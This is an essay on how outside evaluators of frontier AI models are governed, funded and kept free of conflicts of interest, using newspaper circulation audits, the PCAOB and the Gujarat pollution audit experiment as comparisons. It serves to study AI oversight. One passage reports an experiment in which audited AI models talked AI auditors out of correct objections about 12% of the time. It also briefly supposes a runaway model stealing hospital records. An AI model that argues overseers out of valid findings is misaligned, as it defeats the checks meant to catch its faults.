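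If all hundred papers inflate their figures, the chain's loss rises to about $180,000, but a buyer of that size can protect itself in other ways, by bargaining over rates and comparing the sales that follow from advertising in different towns. Brooks told Saba that circulation was only one of the data sets her company used to judge a purchase. If inflation is roughly equal everywhere, the chain can still use the figures to rank the papers correctly, and its competitors are overpaying too.

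The dealer has none of these advantages. Scott Stawski, the newspaper consultant who said local dealers could not interpret an ABC report, also wanted more local advertisers on the board, but admitted he did not know how to get them there. The bylaws do not keep them out today, because any business that advertises may join. But directors are not paid to attend meetings, and Brooks described a lot of preparation for each one. No dealer would do that work to save $1,800 a year, even if 500 local advertisers were together losing $900,000. When the Newsday fraud came out, local advertisers went to court instead.

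A trade association can solve part of this problem by sharing the cost of a seat among many small buyers. *AAM Board of Directors Welcomes ANA's Jackson Bazley* (2025) reports that an executive of the Association of National Advertisers joined the auditor's board in December 2025. But the advertisers in that association needed the least help.

### Bodies owned by one side, and the British committees

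The Association of American Advertisers represented only buyers of advertising. It had a strong incentive to find inflated circulation figures, but it lacked money and could audit only publishers that agreed to it. A buyers' auditor also has an incentive to undercount, because lower circulation means cheaper advertising. Publishers could therefore reasonably suspect the association's examiners of counting low.

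A body of sellers has the opposite strengths. It can open its members' records, pay for experts and agree on methods quickly, but outsiders have little reason to trust its verdict on a member. The closest example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023. The forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good safety practices and supporting standards, advancing the science, and helping to share information. Developers do these jobs well together because each knows things about attacks and failures that the others need. The list does not include the separate job of checking whether a developer has told the truth.

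The ABC checked each publisher's own count, but British broadcasters and advertisers built joint industry committees, each of which commissions a single measurement of the whole market from a research company and owns the results. Barb, which has measured television audiences since 1981, belongs to broadcasters, including the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, and to the advertising agencies' trade body. Before Barb, the BBC and ITV used different methods and published rival viewing figures. Rajar has measured radio audiences since 1992 and belongs to the BBC and the commercial stations' trade body.

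No broadcaster chooses its own measurer under this arrangement, and the committee can replace a poor contractor when the contract ends. But the committee's owners are mostly the companies being measured. They may be slow to adopt a method that makes all of them look smaller, and a newcomer has to deal with a committee of its established rivals. Everyone also relies on a single figure, so any mistake in it affects them all. For AI, the useful part is that the company under test does not choose its own tester. A committee of developers and their customers could commission the same tests for every frontier model, and no developer could drop an evaluator that had embarrassed it.

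### Who could take the advertisers' place

All of these advertising bodies could rely on organised buyers who lost money when a figure was false. AI has several groups that might fill this role. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks demand for audits could come from business customers, insurers, investors or regulators (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

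Business customers most resemble advertisers because they pay, can go to a competitor, and want to know whether a model works as promised. A bank buying an AI system would happily sit on a board that set rules for reporting error rates or leaks of customer data. It would have much less reason to spend effort on whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

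Insurers would be useful directors when the subject was ordinary failures, since they pay when things go wrong, but much less useful when it was catastrophes. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI. But policies have limits, so an insurer that has sold a developer $500 million of cover pays $500 million whether an accident causes $500 million of damage or $50 billion. In the larger accident it bears 1% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to care about the other 99%. Insurers can also exclude the worst cases from their policies.

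Investors' losses are similarly limited, because a shareholder can lose no more than the investment. Investors also have a conflict of interest, because an alarming audit lowers the value of their shares. Kahn notes that a listed company that neglected audits could face shareholder lawsuits if something later went wrong. That gives investors a reason to want an audit, but less reason to want a severe one published before they sell.

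A board made up of customers leaves out those who buy nothing, such as a hospital that has never dealt with the developer but whose records a runaway model steals. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap in policing software, where companies attend to the needs of the police, who are their customers, while the people being policed may want something different. The paper was criticising companies' internal audits, but the criticism would also apply to an outside auditor governed by customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

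One remedy is to give the public a seat. In the United States, the National Advertising Review Board does this on the panels that hear appeals in disputes over advertising claims. According to BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs the board, a panel usually has three members from national advertisers, one from an agency and one from the public sector. The public member loses any vote in which the four industry members side together. The experience of the ABC's buyers suggests that even half the seats may not be enough if the people who hold them have little at stake and little time.

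Giving public directors powers they can use without a majority would help more. Under the Alliance for Audited Media's bylaws, any member may ask for a special investigation of a publication's figures, but the board's chairman then appoints three people from the board or the membership to advise on whether to hold one. An AI auditor could let its public directors order an examination without the other directors' consent, pay them for their time, give them technical staff and let them publish a dissent. Developers should have no say in choosing these directors. Governments are the obvious candidates to choose them, since they answer to people who are not customers and can compel a company to cooperate. But governments are not neutral either, because they buy from the same developers and want their own national industry to win.

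### The people now writing the rules

Evaluators currently write many of the rules for AI evaluation. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published its first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It followed this in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. The signatories ask that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators they admit, that each developer admit several organisations with different expertise, and that evaluators be free to report where they disagree with each other. They also ask for direct access to the company's board. These are sensible demands on developers, but the letter does not specify who should govern the evaluators.

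The ABC's auditors were staff, and the buyers and sellers on its board told them what to count. In the forum, the auditors set their own standards. This has advantages, because they know which kinds of access matter and which promises developers tend to break. But auditors who write their own rules may be lenient about their own faults, and the forum has no organised buyers to object.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticizes the forum on different grounds, tracing ties from many of its twelve members to AI companies and to the charities of billionaires who invested in those companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, was once a policy adviser at OpenAI. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, also advised Transluce when it was starting. The forum's letter lists Dattani as a co-founder of the Artificial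 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI risks.

None of this shows that anybody changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman's argument is about structure and public trust rather than individual misconduct. A small field will always have overlaps, but they do more damage to the forum than they would have done to the ABC. Every ABC director openly worked for an interested company, and the protection came from setting opposed interests against each other. The forum's claim to trust depends on its members having no such interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) also points out that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so.

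AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has a narrower role. Brundage co-founded it and announced it in January 2026 as a think tank that would develop standards and promote audits without becoming a commercial auditor. Separating those roles is wise because an auditor that writes the standard can make it match the service it sells. But AVERI has ties to the rest of the field. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is a founding member of the forum and that its staff helped write AEF-1, which he calls an early "bronze standard". He names two other board members, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick, and the donors include Dattani's insurance company. A three-person board is normal for a think tank with no power over anyone, but it would be far too narrow if a government adopted AVERI's standards as binding rules.

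Other organisations are writing rules too. Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) in September and noted that some developers had issued their own principles. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. Developers could soon be able to choose the easiest set of rules, which publishers could not do after the merger of 1914.

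### The case for a public overseer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a public body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), oversee the private auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its accounts. Until then, American accountants had largely regulated themselves. The PCAOB is a non-profit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing those companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints the board's members and must approve its standards.

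An AI version would be a non-profit that writes auditing standards, subject to final government approval, accredits auditors and withdraws accreditation from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues prefer this to direct government auditing because a non-profit can pay well enough to attract technical experts and can revise its methods quickly. Government approval would give its standards a legitimacy that evaluators cannot create by themselves. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which such a body would supervise. Their support counts in the proposal's favour, although they would also gain if the law required audits.

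The proposal answers the main weakness of the forum, which cannot stop a careless evaluator from working. It also gives people who buy nothing some representation, through the government that approves the standards. The PCAOB's history shows two dangers. Its employees leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms it inspected, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over that and other misconduct. The PCAOB is also exposed to politics, since the SEC's leadership forced out its chairs in 2021 and 2025. Both dangers would be greater for an AI overseer, because evaluators and developers recruit from the same few experts and the White House currently holds that AI companies should police themselves.

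Congress required exactly two of the PCAOB's five members to be current or former certified public accountants, so that the profession would supply expertise without holding a majority. An AI overseer could apply the same limit to people who have worked for developers or evaluators. Fixed terms, with removal only for stated causes, would make it harder for a new administration to replace the members.

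## Paying the auditor and limiting conflicts of interest

Whoever pays an auditor can threaten to stop, and a well-designed board does little to remove that threat. The publishers that the ABC audited also paid it, but it had nearly 1,400 newspaper clients and could withstand losing any one of them. An AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible clients among the frontier developers. It also needs other things from them, above all access to their models and staff, which can matter as much as money.

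### Where the money can come from

The company under audit usually pays. Listed companies pay the accountants who check their books, and audience measurement services pay for the audits they need for accreditation by the Media Rating Council, an American industry body. This puts the cost on a business that can afford it and gains from being believed. But the company that pays usually also chooses the auditor, so it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

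If the users of the findings pay, the audited company loses that power, but many users will try to avoid paying, as advertisers outside the Association of American Advertisers did. Credit rating agencies had similar trouble. They sold ratings to investors until about 1970 and then began charging borrowers instead, probably in part because photocopiers let investors share the ratings. Charging users for findings about AI safety would be even harder, since evaluators publish them for everybody.

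Publishers paid the ABC for their audits, and advertisers and agencies paid it membership dues. The dues gave the ABC some income that publishers could not withdraw.

Many AI evaluators depend on donations. Transluce tells prospective donors that their support helps it operate as an independent laboratory. Donations free an evaluator from relying on developers' money, but donors can have interests of their own. A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropy as too small and too unpredictable to support assessment on the scale needed.

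Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Developers can't cut their budgets, but a government could if it wanted its own AI industry to win. Both bodies need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models.

The remaining choice is a common pool. Companies pay into a fund, and somebody else uses it to choose and pay the auditors.

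### What the ABC charged

In her 2005 article, Saba gave the ABC's prices for daily newspapers. A new member paid a deposit for its first audit and then a yearly fee. The last column of the table compares the fee with the salary the ABC was offering new auditors, about $33,000.

| Daily circulation | Initial deposit | Yearly fee | Fee as share of a new auditor's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,001 to 25,000 | $4,400 | $2,700 | 8% |
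| 25,001 to 50,000 | $5,700 | $6,400 | 19% |
| Over 50,000 | $7,800 | $8,800 | 27% |

If all $8,800 had gone to salary, it would have paid one person for about 14 weeks. Travel, supervision and office costs must have reduced that a good deal.

Every paper with a circulation above 50,000 paid the same fee. A paper with a circulation of 500,000 paid less than 2 cents a year per copy, while one with 20,000 paid 13.5 cents. Large papers had more dealers and delivery routes to check, and they could earn more by inflating their figures, so the ABC collected the least, relative to the work required, from the papers with the most to gain from fraud. The ABC told Saba that its fees had risen by only about 2% a year. A big daily took in tens of millions of dollars a year from advertising, so doubling its fee would have made little difference to its finances, and advertisers would probably have gained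 from the extra checking.

The low fees also affected who did the work. After the frauds of 2004, the ABC set out to hire about 20 more auditors. Its auditors then had an average age of 32, and 30% of them had worked there for less than a year, so many must have been questioning circulation directors with far more experience. Scott Harding, the former ABC chairman, told Saba that looking for fraud everywhere was unrealistic without auditors stationed at the publications all year. Evaluators embedded at AI companies are close to the year-round auditors Harding thought newspapers could not afford.

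### Why many small clients protect an auditor

If 1,400 newspapers pay an auditor an average of $5,000 a year, the total is $7 million, and a large daily's $8,800 is about 0.13% of that. An AI evaluator whose only clients are four developers, each paying $2 million, would get 25% of its income from each.

Suppose both auditors find an embarrassing error. If they report it, there is a 50% chance that the client leaves, so the expected loss is about 0.06% of income for the newspaper auditor and 12.5% for the evaluator. If they keep quiet, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out. Either auditor would then lose a fifth of its income as other clients and readers stopped trusting it, so the expected loss from silence is 1% for both. Financially, the newspaper auditor does better by reporting the error, while the evaluator does better by hiding it.

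More generally, honesty pays when

(chance that the client leaves) × (client's share of income) < (chance of exposure) × (share of income lost on exposure).

With the other numbers unchanged, the evaluator would need more than 50 equal clients before honesty was more profitable than dishonesty. There are fewer than 50 frontier developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside developers, had four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that charged for that work would have been in the same position as the one in the example.

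An auditor's independence depends as much on how likely a client is to leave as on how many clients it has. A newspaper that left the ABC had to explain why to advertisers, who might suspect it had something to hide. A developer that drops an evaluator today faces no comparable penalty, because few customers insist on an outside evaluation before they buy.

Having many clients does not fully protect an auditor from conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm did. An evaluator should also make sure no team's pay or promotion depends on keeping one client happy. Having many clients also does not ensure a thorough search. The ABC had almost no financial reason to protect Newsday, but it still missed the fraud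 there.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment changes an auditor's findings comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator, which could order the factory to close. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid them directly.

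The team took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for a different system. It made these changes together:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditors and repeated the measurements.
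- In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Audit reports were unreliable at the plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney smoke), but 59% were over it when the measurements were repeated. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

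Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. For a typical measure, that is like moving a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Because the two halves of the sample differed only by chance, the new system must have caused these effects. The design cannot show which part of the system did so, because the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a fixed fee and re-checks all at once. Perhaps the auditors became honest because the factory could no longer dismiss them, or because they knew an engineer might re-check their work. The pay for accuracy started a year later, but any difference between the first and second years could also reflect other changes over that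 time.

This uncertainty matters for AI because some parts of the package are much easier to copy than others. If the re-checks produced most of the effect, a developer could keep paying its evaluator as long as a second evaluator repeated a random sample of the tests. If most of the effect came from assigning and paying auditors independently, re-checks would be a poor substitute. Until somebody tests the parts separately, it would be sensible to adopt all of them.

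The Gujarat results also have limits as a guide to AI evaluation. Nobody can check a judgement about catastrophic risk by repeating a measurement, as an engineer can with a factory chimney. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors. If only three evaluators can test competently for biological weapons risk, a random draw among them is partly predictable, although it still stops the developer from choosing. The Gujarat factories also cleaned up under a regulator that could shut them down. Honest reports may do less to change an AI developer's behaviour if nobody has that power.

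### Free tokens and paid evaluators

METR refuses payment from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. In late 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money for this study but received free tokens, the small units of text by which developers measure and price model use, and used them mostly for data analysis.

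Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an evaluator can't call itself financially independent if it takes millions of dollars' worth of tokens, the main product AI companies sell. This is partly right. Tokens used to test the developer's own model aren't a gift, just as the desk and ledgers a publisher lent the ABC's auditor weren't. But tokens used to analyse data replace something the evaluator would otherwise have to buy. If an evaluator with a budget of $20 million receives $2 million worth of tokens for its own analysis, the developer is supplying about a tenth of its resources. Those tokens give the developer less influence than the same amount in cash would, because the evaluator can't spend them on salaries and could switch to a rival's model. Still, an evaluator could easily pay the normal price for its analysis, or at least publish the value of the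 tokens it received and how it used them.

Without fees, an evaluator also has to stay small. The METR team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and it held about fifteen interviews. Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

Anthropic also pays an evaluator, Faculty, which is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty tests models and safeguards and assesses alignment from inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. In the same announcement, Stanciuc reports, Anthropic said that pooled or government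 money would be better but that neither yet existed.

Accenture would depend little on Anthropic's fees. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and it would earn less if its own evaluators reported that a leading model was dangerous. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had the same type of conflict, because $27 million of its $52 million in fees from Enron was for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell many other services to the companies they audit.

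Accenture does not comfortably meet the standards that Anthropic and the evaluators have published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. In an open letter published on 18 September 2026, the same day as the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture has the staff to do the work, which METR does not, and Anthropic has several evaluators. Accenture's findings would be easier to trust if an organisation with no business to lose repeated a sample of its work.

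### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Disclosing a funder late can damage a good test, as the research organisation Epoch AI showed in 2024. In November it announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems written for it by professional mathematicians. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

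OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems as a check. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to be open.

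Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two sets of problems also differed. Still, outsiders could not interpret the result in December, because the company that announced it had paid for the test and held many of the answers, and the only protection was an unwritten promise. An evaluator should refuse any contract that stops it from naming its sponsor. The sponsor should not see the answers, or should at least have its score measured on problems it has never seen.

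### Pooling the money

The proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. That would be a convenient start, but the forum should have no part in deciding who receives the money, because letting contributors pick the evaluators would preserve the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

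A voluntary pool is also weak because contributors can leave. Suppose five developers each contribute $40 million a year, and one leaves after an evaluator publishes a damaging report on it. The pool loses 20% of its income, so everyone it funds has a reason to avoid offending a contributor. This is nearly as bad as having four clients. Contributors could reduce the problem by paying several years in advance, but compulsory contributions would work better. Congress funds the PCAOB mainly through a fee on listed companies that rises with their market value, and a company can't stop paying because it dislikes the results.

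An AI fee could rise with a developer's spending on training, so that those building the most capable models would pay a larger share. The pool's managers could then draw each developer's evaluator from a list of qualified ones. A three-year term would keep evaluators from becoming permanent, and would waste less effort than a new draw every year because they need months to learn how a company works. The managers should also pay a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests.

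### The conflict rules in AEF-1

Changing who pays for an evaluation does not remove the conflicts of interest of the people who carry it out. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is the main attempt to deal with these. It bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts, which Bak-Coleman notes include certain shareholdings. A checklist covers whether anyone works for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation.

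In his second critique, Bak-Coleman points out how much the words "at the same time" leave out. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has just finished consulting for it, can truthfully answer no. So can someone with a job offer from it. He found examples of all these gaps:

- One evaluator on the METR study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer was still no. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers could learn of the talks, but the checklist question did not bring them out.
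- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to its published safety account of the model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Other fields require more than AEF-1 does. The scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and also cover pending job offers. This would add almost no work, since evaluators would only have to answer another question.

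The gap over competitors has also come up in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. An evaluator whose shareholder competes with the company under test may be too harsh as well as too lenient, and its harsh findings would be hard to believe even if correct.

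In a small field, it is much harder to require people with conflicts of interest to step aside than to require disclosure. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been close-knit and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This view has some merit, because a former employee knows which records exist and what an evasive answer sounds like. The rules Bak-Coleman describes for the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology panels that write medical guidelines offer a compromise. A panelist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a recent OpenAI employee could help an evaluation team find its way around the company while others wrote the conclusions. Job talks need a firmer rule, because they are easy to postpone. Anyone who wants to discuss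 a job with the developer should leave the evaluation first or wait until the report is out.

### Friends and donors

METR has stated that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI laboratory employees. Gyges, who quotes METR's statement, thinks it understates the problem and that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, which would mean the two roles did not overlap. A rule that covered pending appointments would also require evaluators to state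 when discussions about such a post began.

The donors' interests are less direct. Bak-Coleman's first critique describes investors in AI companies funding the charities behind evaluators, and Gyges traces one example. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was originally part of. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

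Bak-Coleman expects some readers to object that the donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that the former employees have sold theirs. He responds by asking how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He also criticizes METR using the test in its own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a possible conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

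These ties could bias a finding in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report. But many of the same donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good and has long funded work on AI catastrophes. Those donors might welcome an alarming report. Curi notes that critics have singled out METR staff for their ties to that movement as well as to the companies. Readers can reasonably worry about both biases and have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

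METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it shields Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The survey behind that conclusion had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have left out most of these criticisms. However, METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, so its criticism did no more than embarrass Anthropic. A harder test would be whether METR would publish a finding that Anthropic should not release a model it expected to make billions from.

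Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This is a good idea for any evaluator, because it would be cheap and an outsider can judge better than METR what a reasonable outsider would think. Evaluators should also publish their donors' major holdings in AI companies when they can find out what they are. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets those holdings stay undisclosed.

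### Access as a reward

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still lose its access to that company. Access to unreleased models and internal records lets it do work that few others can, which attracts staff and donations. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who fears that anything less than a glowing report will mean no invitation to the next evaluation, and he argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. Gyges makes the same objection to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which Anthropic can end at any time.

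The ABC depended much less on access to any one publisher than an AI evaluator does on access to any one developer. If one publisher had refused to admit its auditors, the ABC would still have had more than a thousand others to audit, and the publisher would have lost its audited figure. An evaluator with four developers would lose a quarter of its subject matter if one refused access, even if none of them paid it anything. The calculation about clients and income therefore applies to access as well. A pool would not solve this by itself, because a developer could let the pool pay the evaluator and still refuse it access.

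Close contact may also influence an evaluator without any reward. In Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, AI models played both the auditor and the party under audit in 150 borderline cases. In the 25 cases where the audited model could not reply to the auditor's objections, the auditor never wrongly approved it. When it could reply, the audited model talked the auditor out of a correct objection about 12% of the time without offering new evidence. A reminder to rely only on evidence cut this to 4%. The comparison is a little uncertain because a true rate of 12% would produce no errors in 25 cases about 4% of the time. Human evaluators may also behave differently from models.

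In either case, it would help if the evaluator recorded its findings before the developer commented on them, and later published both versions with the reasons for any change. METR did this in its review of the February risk report, releasing the original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

The forum's letter calls for protecting embedded evaluators from retaliation, including by continuing their funding after unflattering findings. To protect their access as well, the contract should run for a fixed term, and the developer should be able to end it early only for stated causes such as a leak of secrets. American securities law has a useful rule for cases where an evaluator is still removed. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor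 then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with that description. If AI developers had to do the same, a developer that removed an evaluator after a critical report would have to announce the removal, and the evaluator could publicly give its own account.

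## Checking a claim against records and independent tests

An auditor with a fair board and secure funding still has to find out whether a claim is true. The ABC's auditors compared the publisher's figure with other records, which a dishonest publisher would also have had to falsify, and asked some subscribers what they had paid, rather than counting newspapers at the presses. AI evaluators can check many of a developer's claims in a similar way, but the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely is much harder to check.

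### The steps of a circulation audit

Under the ABC's 2004 procedure, as Morton described it, publishers attached supporting documents to their six-monthly statements. The ABC released the unaudited figures in a report called FAS-FAX and later issued an audit report covering twelve months. Before the audit, the ABC could catch little more than arithmetic errors and figures that did not match the attached documents. But filing committed the publisher to a number before the auditor arrived, so the publisher could not adjust the claim to fit what the auditor had seen.

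A field auditor then visited the newspaper and read the pressroom reports, which recorded how many copies the presses had run. The auditor could use these to catch a circulation department that claimed more copies than the paper had printed. But the pressroom might have falsified its reports to support the publisher's claim, so the auditor also checked invoices for newsprint, the paper used to print newspapers, and records of how much was in stock.

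Many printed copies never reach a buyer. The auditor therefore examined circulation by category and geographic zone, and the percentage of copies returned unsold. These figures could reveal a newsdealer who never returned anything, or a district with more subscriptions than households. The check on returns was weak because the publisher kept those records, and Morton thought mishandled returns were central to the 2004 frauds.

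The auditor also reviewed prices, discounts and premiums (gifts that came with a subscription). This showed whether copies met the price rule for paid circulation and let the auditor compare claimed sales with the money received. Suppose a paper claims to sell 100,000 copies a day through dealers, who pay it 30 cents for each. Over 360 issues it should receive $10.8 million. If the ledgers show only $9.5 million, dealers paid for about 88,000 copies a day. The Chicago Sun-Times found its own fraud this way, when a new publisher noticed that revenue did not match reported sales. The comparison fails if the publisher secretly refunds the buyers.

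### The newsprint check

Take an invented paper that claims a circulation of 500,000. It starts the year with 4,000 tonnes of newsprint, buys 37,000 and has 5,000 left at the end, so it has used 36,000 tonnes. About 5% goes to waste in torn rolls and spoiled copies, which leaves 34,200 tonnes. If a copy weighs 200 grams, each tonne makes 5,000 copies, and the paper can have printed at most

34,200 × 5,000 ÷ 360 = 475,000 copies a day.

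The claim of 500,000 fails unless one of the inputs is wrong. The publisher might reply that its presses waste almost nothing, or that a copy weighs only 190 grams. Either would raise the maximum to 500,000, so the auditor has to weigh back issues and read the pressroom's waste records.

The check is strong because the invoice comes from a paper mill, which has no stake in the newspaper's circulation figure. To pass with an inflated figure, a publisher would have to forge the mill's documents or buy more newsprint. Printing another 25,000 copies a day takes about 1,900 tonnes of newsprint a year, including waste, which costs nearly $1 million at $500 a tonne.

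Checking a circulation claim against newsprint use sets only a maximum, so it misses copies that a publisher prints and dumps. If the paper sells 420,000 copies a day but prints 475,000 and throws away the unsold copies, a claim of 475,000 matches the newsprint used. Some publishers might think the higher figure worth the cost of the extra copies.

### Asking the subscribers

The ABC did not have enough staff to trace every copy, so it interviewed a random sample of subscribers. If 20 of 400 subscribers interviewed deny having paid, the estimated share of false subscriptions is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. For a paper claiming 300,000 subscribers, the estimate is 15,000 false subscriptions, with the true number probably between 9,000 and 21,000. Halving the margin would take four times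 as many interviews.

Interviews can expose a false subscription even when the ledgers and the newsprint are consistent with it. They also introduce errors, because people forget what they paid or don't know that someone else in the household paid. They don't cover newsstand sales. Most seriously, the auditor has to start from the publisher's own list of names. If the auditor drew 500 names and could not find 100 of them, those 100 people might have moved or might never have existed. In the worst case, all 100 would be false, and adding the 20 false subscriptions found among the rest would bring the false share to 120 out of 500, or 24%. The auditor should therefore publish the number of people it failed to reach and visit some of the addresses.

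### Repeating a developer's tests

Unlike the ABC, an AI evaluator can produce the figure again. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not find an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

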